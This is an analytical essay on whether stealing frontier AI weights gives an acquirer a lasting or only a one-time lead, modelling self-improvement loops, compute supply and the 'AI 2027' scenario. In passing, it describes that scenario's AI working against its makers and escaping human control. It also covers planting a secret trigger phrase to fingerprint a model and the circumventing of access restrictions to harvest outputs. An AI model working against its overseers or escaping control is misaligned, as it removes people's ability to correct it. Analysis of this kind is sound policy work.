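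The 15% threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9% figure. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the higher estimate, while research effort only triples, the threshold drops to about 7%, and 9% would exceed it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to rise as models take over more of the work. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger is reasonable for the present, but it is little evidence about a model stolen two years from now.

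This doesn't contradict Tadepalli either. His conditions describe where progress ends up as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%, while the 9% describes a period when people still did most of the research. The loop could be too weak today but become strong enough later.

Fast progress alone would not settle whether AI self-improvement can accelerate on its own. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares the process to an epidemic, with a reproduction number equal to the gain in research productivity from a small improvement, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above one, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of models. Large spending can produce fast progress while the number is below one, and progress looks ordinary at first when the number has just passed one. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have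 recently improved almost twice as fast as before is therefore compatible with a number above or below one. Stronger evidence that it is above one would be a series of model generations in which each step in capability sped up research by more than the last.

### What the condition would mean for a theft

Without automated researchers, the gain from stolen methods fades, because the growth rate of *A* falls as *A* rises. Automated researchers add a force in the opposite direction. Suppose that AI does all the research, so that research output is proportional to *Z*, the compute that runs the researchers, times their efficiency, A^η. Putting this into the equation for progress gives

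growth rate of A ∝ Z^λ × A^(λη−β)

If λη is smaller than β, a higher *A* still means slower growth, and a stolen lead shrinks. If the two are equal, the lead stays the same proportion forever, so the theft has exactly a level effect. If λη is larger, a higher *A* means faster growth, so the acquirer's growth rate rises after the theft and keeps rising. Each month the acquirer gets further ahead of where it would have been without the theft, so the theft gives more than a level effect.

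Even so, the gain in calendar time stays fixed, because on constant compute the acquirer follows the same curve, only sooner. But a two-year lead is worth a factor of four when efficiency doubles annually and about 17 million when it doubles monthly. For an acquirer competing with others, a lead under monthly doubling is hardly a one-time gain in any useful sense.

Compute doesn't appear in the condition itself. An acquirer with few chips is on the same side of the threshold as the developer, at least if the same improvements work for both. Burtsev reaches a similar result in his simplest model, where more compute or effort speeds up progress without changing whether the loop amplifies itself. What compute does set is the timing. Solving the equation, efficiency becomes infinite after a time of

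1 / ((λη − β) × g₀)

where g₀ is the growth rate of *A* at the start. Infinity is an artefact of the algebra, since physical limits would intervene, but the formula gives a usable date for when progress becomes extremely fast. The starting growth rate is proportional to Z^λ. An acquirer with a tenth of the developer's compute therefore takes ten times as long if λ is 1, and about three times as long if λ is 0.5.

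Neither Eth and Davidson nor Tadepalli works out this case, and Tadepalli considers his model unsuited to fully automated research. But with no human tasks left, only his efficiency condition matters, and the calculation becomes the one Eth and Davidson had in mind. The table shows the months to runaway if the developer's efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it every month and the acquirer starts with the same technology and a tenth of the developer's compute.

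| Efficiency returns | Developer, λ = 1 | Acquirer, λ = 1 | Developer, λ = 0.5 | Acquirer, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 22 | 221 | 44 | 140 |
| 1.5 | 4.3 | 43 | 8.7 | 27 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 29 | 5.8 | 18 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 22 | 4.3 | 14 |

At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for returns, the acquirer would wait 12 to 18 years. Over that period, growth in its chip stock would matter far more than the loop, and the theft would look like a one-time gain. At returns of 2, the wait would be 1.5 to 2.5 years, which is short enough to matter to a government planning today. The view that software can outrun compute therefore has little bearing on a thief with few chips unless returns are well above one.

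The acquirer would also fall behind a developer that was running the same loop. With returns of 2 and λ at 1, the developer reaches runaway after 2.9 months, when the acquirer's efficiency has risen by only 23%. A single theft would make the acquirer's progress accelerate, but to catch up it would have to steal again, or the developer would have to stop or slow down.

The discussion so far assumes that the acquirer has the developer's methods as well as its weights. If it has only the weights, it can still use the stolen model to do research, but the model must first rediscover the methods behind it. Suppose the acquirer's own methods are half as efficient as the developer's. With returns of 2 and λ at 1, the rediscovery lengthens the time to runaway by about 30%, from 29 months to 37. Lacking the methods delays the acquirer less here than in the model without automated researchers, because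 the stolen model is good at the research needed to replace them. This assumes the stolen model can do that research on the acquirer's fewer chips.

If people still do some of the tasks, the size of the acquirer's staff matters too. In Tadepalli's model, a laboratory with 200 researchers and a stolen model that can do half of their work can never exceed the output of about 1,200 researchers, however many chips it has. A developer with 2,000 researchers and the same model has a ceiling ten times as high. In his model, the theft mainly gives the acquirer capability, which it can't get by running more copies of a weaker model.

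Burtsev also considers several laboratories that learn from one another. Improvements that circulate between them can make the group self-amplifying even if no laboratory is self-amplifying on its own. Theft moves improvements in only one direction, and in his equations a one-way flow can't make a group self-amplifying. The acquirer's discoveries would also have to reach the developer, for example through publications.

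### Experiments and training runs

The case so far has a serious gap, because automated researchers may be of little use without compute to run their experiments. Tadepalli models only inference compute, and he says his model can't show whether a shortage of experimental or training compute would prevent an explosion. He calls experimental compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues hold training compute fixed in their basic model and say the need for experiments could weaken the loop as labor becomes abundant.

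Suppose the equation is extended so that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of automated labor and experiments. If better software yields more labor but no more experiments, the efficiency returns have to exceed 2 before progress accelerates, and few published central estimates are that high. If better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs at the same rate, the threshold stays at 1.

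Forethought expects experiments to need less compute. If algorithmic progress let a laptop train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Many automated researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch bugs before a run and stop each run once the result was clear. Research could shift to areas that need little compute, such as better prompts or better software around an existing model. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which suggests that small experiments can substitute for large ones.

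The GPT-4 example is the best evidence of these, but it is about how a known method behaves as it is scaled up. It doesn't show that a small trial reveals which of two new methods will work better at full size, and most research compute is spent on making that judgment. Eth and Davidson don't claim to have settled the point. Cunningham and colleagues say the one attempt to estimate directly how well labor can replace experimental compute was inconclusive.

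Training time is a separate obstacle. A leading model takes months to train, and a better successor can't do research until its training is finished. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the next run can be a third as long and still have ten times the effective compute. Repeated often enough, this would shrink training runs towards zero, so training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

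In Burtsev's equations, a delay of this kind limits how fast a laboratory's gains can grow, however much compute it has. The gains can multiply by the reproduction number only once per development cycle, so with a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, they can at most double every half year. The three-month runaway in the table above could therefore happen only if cycles became very short.

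This limit constrains a developer with abundant chips more than an acquirer whose loop was already slow, so the gap between them could be narrower than tenfold. But the acquirer needs ten times as long for a training run of the same size, so it would have to wait or train smaller successors that might be worse at research than the model it stole.

Even a loop that takes off may not last. In Burtsev's model, progress within one research approach gets harder as the approach nears its limits, and the reproduction number falls back below one. Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar "growth spurt". If a training process has two necessary steps that use equal compute, and AI can speed up only one, perfecting that step saves at most half of the compute. Some components also have little room to improve. For example, the speed of low-level code that already runs at 50% of the hardware's maximum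 can at most double.

Even a temporary explosion would have a lasting effect. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number rises only slightly above one and drops back before the system reaches general human-level ability, yet the system gets there in about 13 years instead of 24. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates mean little. An acquirer's progress would speed up for a while and then return to the pace its compute allows, but its lead could by then be much larger than the one it got from the stolen weights.

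## The view that stolen AI can speed up the supply of compute

The case for a one-time gain assumes that the stolen model doesn't change how fast the acquirer's compute grows. If the model helped the acquirer add chips faster year after year, the acquirer's long-run pace of AI progress would rise, because compute growth sets that pace.

A single jump in the chip stock would move the acquirer ahead only once, so the supply of chips has to keep improving for the gain to grow. AI could help with chip design, manufacturing, data centers and finance, which differ a lot in how much of the work happens on a computer.

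### Chip design

Engineers design a new chip in software, describing the circuits in code, laying them out and running simulations to find mistakes. A factory then makes the first samples, which engineers test before volume production begins. A capable model could do much of the design work, but it could do little to shorten the months that wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips, spend passing through the machines.

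Suppose a chip company needs 24 months for each generation, 15 for design and nine for manufacturing and testing, and each generation gives 2.25 times as much compute per dollar as the last. Compute per dollar then grows 1.5-fold a year. If automation cut design to five months, a generation would take 14 months and compute per dollar would double every year. With spending growing as before, a chip stock that had been tripling every year would eventually quadruple every year. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how faster chip design could in principle speed up compute growth and so provide more than a one-time gain.

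The example is generous because it assumes each generation still brings the full gain. Much of the gain comes from finer manufacturing processes, which depend on new machines as well as new designs. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how investment, compute and automation affect one another, also has hardware progress slowing as it approaches physical limits. And an acquirer can use a better design only if some factory is able and willing to make it.

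*GATE* also applies software gains to every chip an actor already has, but hardware gains only to new purchases. Suppose a single design improvement doubles the compute a dollar buys, and 30% of the old stock drops out each year, roughly the rate Epoch AI uses. An acquirer whose compute would have tripled in a year ends that year with about 1.8 times what it would have had without the improvement. If its compute would have grown only 1.5-fold, it ends up with 1.5 times as much. Doubling software efficiency would have immediately doubled the effective compute in both cases.

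### Yields and new factories

Some of the chips on every wafer are faulty, and the yield is the share that works. Raising the yield produces more chips without new machines or buildings. Software can help, since engineers trace faults by analysing measurements from many wafers, but they can confirm a fix only by running more wafers. The yield also cannot exceed 100%, so a factory at 80% could increase its output by at most a quarter. A factory at 20%, as might happen in a country making advanced chips with inferior equipment, could increase its output up to fivefold, but it could make that gain only once.

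Beyond that, more output needs more factories. *GATE* cites a 2021 estimate that a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Crews must put up the building, and technicians must install and adjust machines from a few specialised suppliers. A model that works only on software could plan the project and perhaps shorten the adjustment period, but physical work takes most of the time. The estimate predates models that could help, so it is a starting point for guessing how much time they might save.

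An acquirer whose compute triples every year matches stolen weights worth ten times its own best model after about a year, before a factory started on the day of the theft could open. If its compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, the stolen model stays ahead for 2.8 years, long enough to help plan the factory and then raise its yield. Using stolen AI to help build new factories therefore matters most for an actor that is short of chips, provided it can obtain the machines.

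### Data centers and electricity

Chips also need buildings, cooling and a large supply of electricity. The slow steps are getting permission to build, connecting to the grid or installing generators, and the construction itself. A model could draft permit applications, schedule contractors and design the cooling. It could also get more computation from a fixed power supply by managing how the chips run. This may be the quickest gain because it requires only software.

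Some delays are political rather than technical. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-center projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Better planning software would not have saved many of them. A government that can overrule local objections already avoids this delay, so a stolen model would save it less time here than it would an American company.

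Installing chips faster can also raise running compute only so far. If every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 had been running since the day it was sold, the world's running compute would have been 25% to 67% higher, based on Epoch AI's estimates of how many chips were running. Once every chip ran from the day of sale, running compute could grow no faster than sales.

### Money for chips

Earning money to buy more chips is the route that requires the least physical work from the model. The non-profit 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, imagines chips that cost about $2 an hour to run and can do the work of a human knowledge worker. These chips might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and their owners would spend the proceeds on more chips, which would earn more still. 80,000 Hours considers the evidence for this loop stronger than the evidence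 for the loop in which AI develops better algorithms.

The strength of the loop depends on how much each chip earns. *GATE* uses a price of about $30,000 for an H100. If a chip costs $2 an hour and earns $20, it would pay for another one in ten weeks. At $200 an hour it would take less than a week, and at $2.50 almost seven years, by which time the chip would probably be obsolete. High earnings would fall as more chips competed for the same work.

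No supply chain could double output every ten weeks, so in the optimistic cases money would stop being the constraint. *GATE* represents this with adjustment costs, which make each unit of compute more expensive the faster the stock expands. Let *x* be the compute added in a year as a multiple of the existing stock. With one scaling parameter set to 1 for simplicity, each unit costs

((1 + x)^χ − 1) / (χx)

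times what it would cost without bottlenecks. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2. The table uses 3.

| Compute added in a year, as a multiple of the existing stock | Cost per unit, relative to no bottlenecks |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7.0 |

An actor that buys chips equal to three times its existing stock in a year, instead of chips equal to that stock, pays nine times as much in total. At that rate, ten times the money buys only about 3.1 times as many chips. After depreciation, the stock would grow 3.8-fold in the year instead of 1.7-fold. To repeat that growth the next year, the budget would have to rise another 3.8-fold, less whatever cheaper chips saved. A single budget increase therefore gives a burst of growth and leaves a larger stock, but growth stays faster only if the budget keeps growing faster.

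These costs apply to the world as a whole. A small buyer pays roughly the same for each chip however many it orders, because its orders hardly strain the supply chain. An acquirer could be such a buyer if it had access to the world market. If export controls shut it out, it would depend on its own factories, and its costs would rise the faster it expanded them.

### When the loops feed themselves

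Cunningham and colleagues combine the effects of money and research in one model. Better AI raises output, which can mean a country's GDP or one company's revenue. That output pays for more compute, and more compute produces better AI. They call it self-evident that this loop already operates inside individual companies, which can buy more chips and data as they grow.

Progress accelerates by itself in this model if the combined strength of three loops exceeds one. In the research loop, better models find better methods, which lead to better models. In the training loop, better models bring in money for training compute and data. In the laboratory loop, that money pays for experiments and automated researchers, which improve the methods. In symbols, the condition is

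pa/β + b(t + d) + ba(e + i)/β > 1

As before, β measures how much harder improvement gets as methods get better. Every other letter is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%:

- *a*, *t* and *d* are the rises in a model's capability from more algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data
- *p*, *e* and *i* are the rises in the speed of algorithmic progress from more capability, experimental compute and inference compute for research
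- *b* is the rise in output, and so in the money for compute and data, from more capability.

When compute is fixed, the condition depends only on the research loop, pa/β. The other two loops both contain *b*, so they drop out if better models bring in no money. The formula assumes that every extra dollar of output adds to compute in the same proportion, with no adjustment costs.

A theft raises the acquirer's capability directly and leaves most of the letters unchanged, although *p* may rise if the stolen model can take over more of the research. If the sum is below one, the gain still fades, but more slowly the closer the sum is to one. If the sum is above one, the theft puts the acquirer further along an accelerating path, so its chip stock would grow faster than it would have without the theft, as the exception requires. Of the letters, *b* depends most on the acquirer being a thief.

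Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated this condition, which needs five numbers that the simpler one does not, but their figures allow a rough version. They estimate from a survey that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by 9%. The threshold is 15%, so the research loop comes to about 0.6. If research staff take a third of research spending and compute takes the rest, ignoring data, the two money loops supply the remaining 0.4 needed to reach 1 when each index point brings in just under 4% more money for compute.

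That looks small for an AI company, at about 1.8-fold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, while the revenue of leading AI companies has grown around threefold a year. But some of that growth came from customers discovering older models rather than from better ones. Companies also pay for much of their compute with investors' money, which depends on expectations as well as on what current models earn.

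The result is very different for a whole country. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise output by 0.8% over the next three. Even if the index rose by only 16 points in that time, output would rise by 0.05% a point, less than a fiftieth of what the condition requires. Executives may well be underestimating AI's effect, but they would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for the condition to hold.

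Companies and countries differ so much because a company can take customers and capital from the rest of the economy, while a country as a whole mostly can't. A government can still spend a larger share of GDP on chips, but that share can't rise forever, and once it stops rising, spending grows only as fast as the economy.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model the general case of several research fields helping one another. Better software might help engineers design better chips, for example, and better chips speed up software research. The paper finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome the diminishing returns to ideas. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes the economic loop simply, as every dollar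 spent on running AI eventually returning more than a dollar of output.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Growth in the simulation becomes infinite within six years, even with bottlenecks, if automation spreads to further tasks quickly enough. Infinite growth can't happen, but the result suggests that once software research is fully automated, a little automation elsewhere may be enough to make growth accelerate. This is the best argument that a model confined to software could still speed up the supply of chips.

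Speeding up the supply of compute helps a thief less than it seems to. Stolen weights worth ten times the acquirer's best model stay ahead for at most three of the six years. The acquirer would also need an economy that put the automation to use and a model that could already do all software research. With such a model, the feedback loop through software alone might well matter sooner than the one through chips.

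### The thief's position

Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model was unreleased, he expects the developer to release its best model and undercut the copy. The developer might also recognise its own model by training it to react to a secret phrase and then trying the phrase on the suspect service. If the thief were a government, public proof of the theft would damage its diplomatic relations.

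A thief could sell the weights privately to another state. Banerjee mentions a price of $100 million or more, though he doubts they are worth much. At $30,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,300 H100s, or 0.2% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The acquirer could also let its own companies use the model quietly, which would raise output without leaving obvious evidence, but it would earn little if it had few chips to run the model on. So *b* is small for most thieves, and the condition is close to the one for fixed compute.

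A government doesn't have to wait for revenue, because it can tax, borrow and order state companies to build. But because of adjustment costs, a government that already spends as much on chips as its suppliers can absorb gains little from a larger budget. A similar point follows almost by construction in *GATE*, where a single planner, rather than competing companies, chooses investment for the whole economy. Even that planner can't expand the chip stock quickly without paying far more for each chip.

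A stolen model could also persuade a hesitant government to spend more. In an optional part of *GATE*, investors revise their beliefs about how much compute automation requires as they see results. A working model would be strong evidence, particularly if the developer had not yet released it. This might be the fastest channel, since a government can change its budget in months. But the government would decide to spend more only once, and the developer's own release would probably have prompted that decision before long.

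Stolen AI can still help with engineering, but that help counts as a gain from the theft only while the stolen model does the work better than open models or the acquirer's own. An open model can already write code for chip design.

Suppose the extra help lasts two years and raises the growth of the acquirer's compute from threefold to fourfold a year, after which growth returns to threefold. The acquirer ends up with about 1.8 times as many chips as it would have had. Once the extra experiments have improved its methods, its effective compute is about 3.2 times as high, which puts it roughly six months ahead of where it would have been. The lead from the weights themselves fades as the acquirer trains newer models, but this lead lasts for as long as the acquirer keeps adding 1.8 times as many chips each year as it would have without the theft.

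## The view that a one-time gain can decide a short race

The gains estimated so far, from stolen weights, stolen methods or extra chips, mostly come to between a few months and a year of progress, which is small over a decade. But some people expect the contest over advanced AI to end within a year or two of the first models that can do AI research. In that case, the acquirer would only have to reach some important capability while the stolen model was still better than anything else it could use. It would not matter if its progress later slowed to the old rate.

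### Thresholds that a temporary lead could cross

In this argument, a threshold is a level of capability that lets an actor do something important it couldn't do before. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, gives the usual examples of what stolen American models could help China do: attack infrastructure through unknown software flaws, strengthen its armed forces and speed up its AI research. The Chinese military already uses openly published American models, so it would probably use stolen ones too.

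Some thresholds are absolute, such as being good enough to find dangerous flaws in power-grid software. Others are relative. An army, for example, gains a decisive advantage only if its systems are better than its opponent's. Theft can't give the acquirer a decisive advantage over the developer's own country, because on the day of the theft both sides have the same model and the acquirer usually has fewer chips to run it on. But theft can stop the developer's country from getting too far ahead, and it can put the acquirer well ahead of third countries that have neither the model nor the chips.

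A lead of a few months matters most where software alone is enough, as in hacking and AI research. New weapons need testing and factories, so a stolen model could easily be obsolete before the first weapon was built.

AI models' hacking ability has also improved fairly predictably. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers the ability of the best 2026 models to find real software vulnerabilities to be in line with earlier trends. If that continues, open models will reach any given level of hacking ability some months after the best closed ones, and stealing a closed model would give an attacker that ability earlier by roughly that lag. The harm an attacker could do in those months depends on how fast defenders, who may have the same model or a better one, fix the vulnerabilities.

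### The theft in *AI 2027*

The most detailed description of a theft in a short race is *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario, whose writers include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, draws on trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It is still fiction, and its numbers are guesses.

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months in mid-2026. Chinese intelligence thinks it may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights. Stealing the current model, Agent-1, would speed up China's research by nearly 50%. If the spies wait, they could get a better model, but OpenBrain's security could also become too strong for them to beat. They wait, and in February 2027 they steal Agent-2, which OpenBrain uses internally and has not released.

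Agent-2 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress three times as fast as it would be without AI. The AI Futures Project credits better algorithms with about half of all progress, so with compute growing at its normal speed, the overall pace doubles. The algorithmic speedup then increases quickly.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's speed-up of algorithmic progress | DeepCent's position |
|---|---|---|
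| Early to mid-2026 | 1.5-fold | About six months behind |
| January to February 2027 | 3-fold | Steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | 4-fold | Works on running Agent-2 efficiently |
| June 2027 | 10-fold | Not given |
| August 2027 | 25-fold | Two months behind, with a 10-fold speed-up |
| September 2027 | 50-fold | Two months behind |

At the time of the theft, DeepCent's main site has 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 40% of China's AI compute, and OpenBrain has twice as much. This starting point has held up reasonably well. EU 2031's *Compute Forecast* compares the group's assumption that China would have 11% of world AI compute in 2026 with a recent Epoch AI estimate of 11.5%.

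DeepCent first uses the stolen model, Agent-2, to make better use of its existing chips, which are a mixture of types that are hard to run together. Within a month or so, Agent-2 brings their utilisation close to American levels. This quickly increases DeepCent's usable compute without any new chips, but DeepCent can make this gain only once.

DeepCent never takes the lead. In August it progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute, and by November it is three months behind. That is half its lag in calendar time before the theft, but the gap in algorithms has grown. The six-month lag in February 2027 equals about a year of progress by human researchers working without AI. The two-month lag in August, when AI's multiplier on the pace of research is climbing from 10 to 25, equals nearly three years.

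The equation for automated research, used earlier for runaway progress, gives similar lags. If two laboratories start with the same technology and follow the same path, the one with half the compute takes 2^λ times as long to reach each point. If λ is 0.5, that laboratory is 1.8 months behind after six months and 2.6 after nine. If λ is 1, it is 3 and 4.5 months behind. The scenario's lags of two and three months are closer to the results for λ = 0.5, although DeepCent also has a spy inside OpenBrain until August.

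The same reasoning shows how long a theft narrows the developer's lead. Suppose the acquirer was six months behind, catches up through the theft and learns nothing from the developer afterwards. The table gives the time until it is six months behind again.

| Developer's compute, relative to the acquirer's | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 11 months | 7.5 months |
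| 10 times | 9 months | 7 months |

Ten months after the theft, OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every kind of thinking. By then, an acquirer with half of OpenBrain's compute would still be closer to OpenBrain than it was before the theft, but one with a tenth would already have lost what it gained.

### What the forecasters have revised

The race is short because of an assumption about software. AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates nine months between a superhuman coder and superintelligence with no growth in training compute. Anyone who thinks compute sets the pace would expect a much longer race. The group thought events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, the ten months become more than four years, and an acquirer with half the compute would have lost its advantage long before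 the end.

The forecasters have since come to expect a slower race. In November 2025, they explained that 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence when they published, but that their median dates were somewhat later. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. Much of the change comes from smaller research speed-ups before full automation. In a later update, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. It also added to the model the training needed to apply software improvements, which makes very fast progress less likely.

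A later date for automated coding hardly affects the argument by itself, since a thief could steal a model later. The other two changes matter more. If models that automate only part of research speed it up less than the group thought, stealing one before full automation is worth less. The added training time lengthens the period between milestones, which gives the developer longer to use its compute advantage.

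The evidence on early speed-ups is mixed. METR found that Anthropic's models have recently improved almost twice as fast as before. By the scenario's accounting, that would mean algorithmic progress is running at between two and three times its old pace, which is about the pace in the scenario for late 2026. But METR's figure depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, and its range covers both the original guess and a much smaller one.

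### What the acquirer could have used anyway

A theft is worth only the stolen model's advantage over the alternatives, so the acquirer's normal lag matters. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. The Cipher Brief's piece gave an earlier range of seven to ten months. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 3.6 times in effective compute, well short of the tenfold advantage in the earlier worked example.

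These lags compare released models, but a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. As Banerjee argues, unreleased models are the better target for theft, at least if they speed up AI research a lot. The Cipher Brief also names unreleased models as the main concern, including models developers build specifically to help with their own research.

The scenario allows a rough estimate of the gain. In July 2027, five months after the theft, other American companies release models that come close to Agent-2. DeepCent might by then have bought access to one of them or copied much of its behavior. So for about five months, the theft makes DeepCent the only laboratory outside OpenBrain with a model that strong. If its own models would have sped up algorithmic progress 1.5-fold and Agent-2 speeds it up threefold, DeepCent gains 1.5 extra months of ordinary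 progress in each of those five months, or seven to eight in all. With the fivefold speed-up that Banerjee imagines, it would gain 17 or 18. With half the developer's compute, DeepCent might get only half of either amount.

The acquirer's rival also keeps its own copy of the model. In the scenario, OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running about 200,000 copies of Agent-3, the successor to Agent-2. DeepCent has half the compute, so it could run 100,000 copies of the same model at the same share. The acquirer could also train a smaller, cheaper model on the stolen one's output. The Cipher Brief raises the concern that this technique would let Chinese companies get around chip controls. In the scenario, OpenBrain also uses it to make versions of its models that cost a tenth as much to run. Since both sides can do this, each can run more copies, but the ratio between them stays the same.

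### Copying through public interfaces

An outsider can get part of a model's ability without its weights by asking the model many questions through its public interface and training another model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but it is contentious when a company uses it on a rival's model against the rival's terms.

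Just Security reports that three American companies described such copying publicly or to Congress in February 2026. OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had got around its access restrictions to collect model outputs. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of improperly obtaining more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning, Moonshot on tool use and MiniMax on coding. Google described similar attempts on its Gemini models and found that they had become more common over the previous year.

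American officials had made similar charges before. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, claimed in early 2025 that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models. In February 2026 a senior official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips.

These accounts come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse and from a government that restricts those firms' access to chips. The article that collects them argues for sanctions, but it concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much ability a given copying campaign transfers. If DeepSeek did have smuggled chips, they would explain some of its progress, and copying would explain less of it.

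Copying a model by training on its answers is only a partial substitute for stealing its weights. The copy learns the behavior that its maker thought to ask about, and training it takes compute. Copying also works only on released models, so it lowers the value of stealing those but not the value of stealing an unreleased model like Agent-2.

On the other hand, a company can copy each new model as it comes out. Repeated copying could keep a follower at a fairly constant distance behind the leader, whereas a single theft brings it close only temporarily. The lag may be as short as seven months partly because copying works. If American companies stopped the copying, the lag would probably grow, making the weights more valuable to steal.

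### When a few months are enough

In the scenario, the stolen model is useful for five months and speeds up algorithmic progress threefold, so DeepCent can use it to make at most 15 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. With half the developer's compute, it would make more like eight to eleven months of progress. DeepCent could use the stolen model itself to cross a threshold within that distance of Agent-2's ability. It would reach a more distant threshold with later models, many of which it could have had without the theft. It needs no further progress to reach a hacking threshold that Agent-2 has already passed.

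A very fast race could also end in a near tie. The AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI speeds up research a hundredfold and the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every few days. It might halve only five to ten times before progress ran into limits. Ten halvings would take the leader about five weeks, and a follower starting from the same point with half the compute would need seven to ten weeks. The leader's advantage would last two to five weeks and would matter only if the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

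The developer's reaction can shorten or lengthen the acquirer's advantage. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, expected that the American government would learn of the theft within a month and help OpenBrain tighten its security. He estimated that security that could withstand the most capable states would take about a year to reach, even with top priority. In the scenario, retaliatory American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has already isolated its main data center. The White House also considers giving OpenBrain the data centers of other American companies, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%, against DeepCent's 10%. By the earlier table, a five-to-one advantage would put DeepCent six months behind again within 7.5 to 11 months of the theft.

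The developer could also slow down, for example after finding a safety problem. In the scenario, evidence emerges in autumn 2027 that OpenBrain's newest model is working against its makers. An oversight committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to stop using it, and opponents of a pause argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. In one of the two endings, the committee votes 6 to 4 to continue, and the AI eventually escapes human control.

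The theft of Agent-2 cuts by about two-thirds the time OpenBrain could pause to fix the problem without losing its lead. If OpenBrain stopped, DeepCent, with half the compute, would need 2.8 to 4 months to make up its two-month lag. It would have needed 8.5 to 12 months to make up the six-month lag it had before the theft.

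## Does algorithmic progress need growing compute?

The calculations so far treat a better method as a multiplier that works equally well at any scale, but some methods save little compute in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. If most progress has come from such methods, an acquirer whose compute grows slowly would gain less than these calculations imply, both from stolen methods and from an AI researcher that invents new ones.

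### The 22,000-fold estimate

For some years the usual figure for progress in training methods came from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared hundreds of language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The compute developers actually used rose about ten-million-fold.

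Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone and credit the rest to better methods. Economists infer technical progress in a similar way, from the growth that extra workers and machines don't explain. But training runs got bigger almost every year, so it is hard to separate the effect of time from the effect of scale. If a method invented in 2017 saves more compute in larger training runs, the data will look as if researchers kept inventing better methods.

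The estimate has another weakness, which Anson Ho acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His group assumed that software quality depends only on the date, as if all laboratories were equally good at any moment. He accepts that this is false and that correcting it might make the estimated progress as much as nine times slower. The tenfold yearly rate mentioned earlier, which covers all stages of training, is his best guess, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

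### Experiments on old and new methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to settle the matter by rerunning older methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025; figures here are from the 2026 revision). They started with a small modern Transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models. They swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to predict text equally well. Most swaps made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. When they restored four older components at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute, although the separate results multiply to 3.55.

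They then trained modern Transformers, Transformers with components from around 2017, and LSTMs at many sizes, up to 29 million weights. The LSTM was the standard network for language before Transformers and reads text one token at a time. For each of the three families, they fitted a curve showing how prediction error falls as training compute rises.

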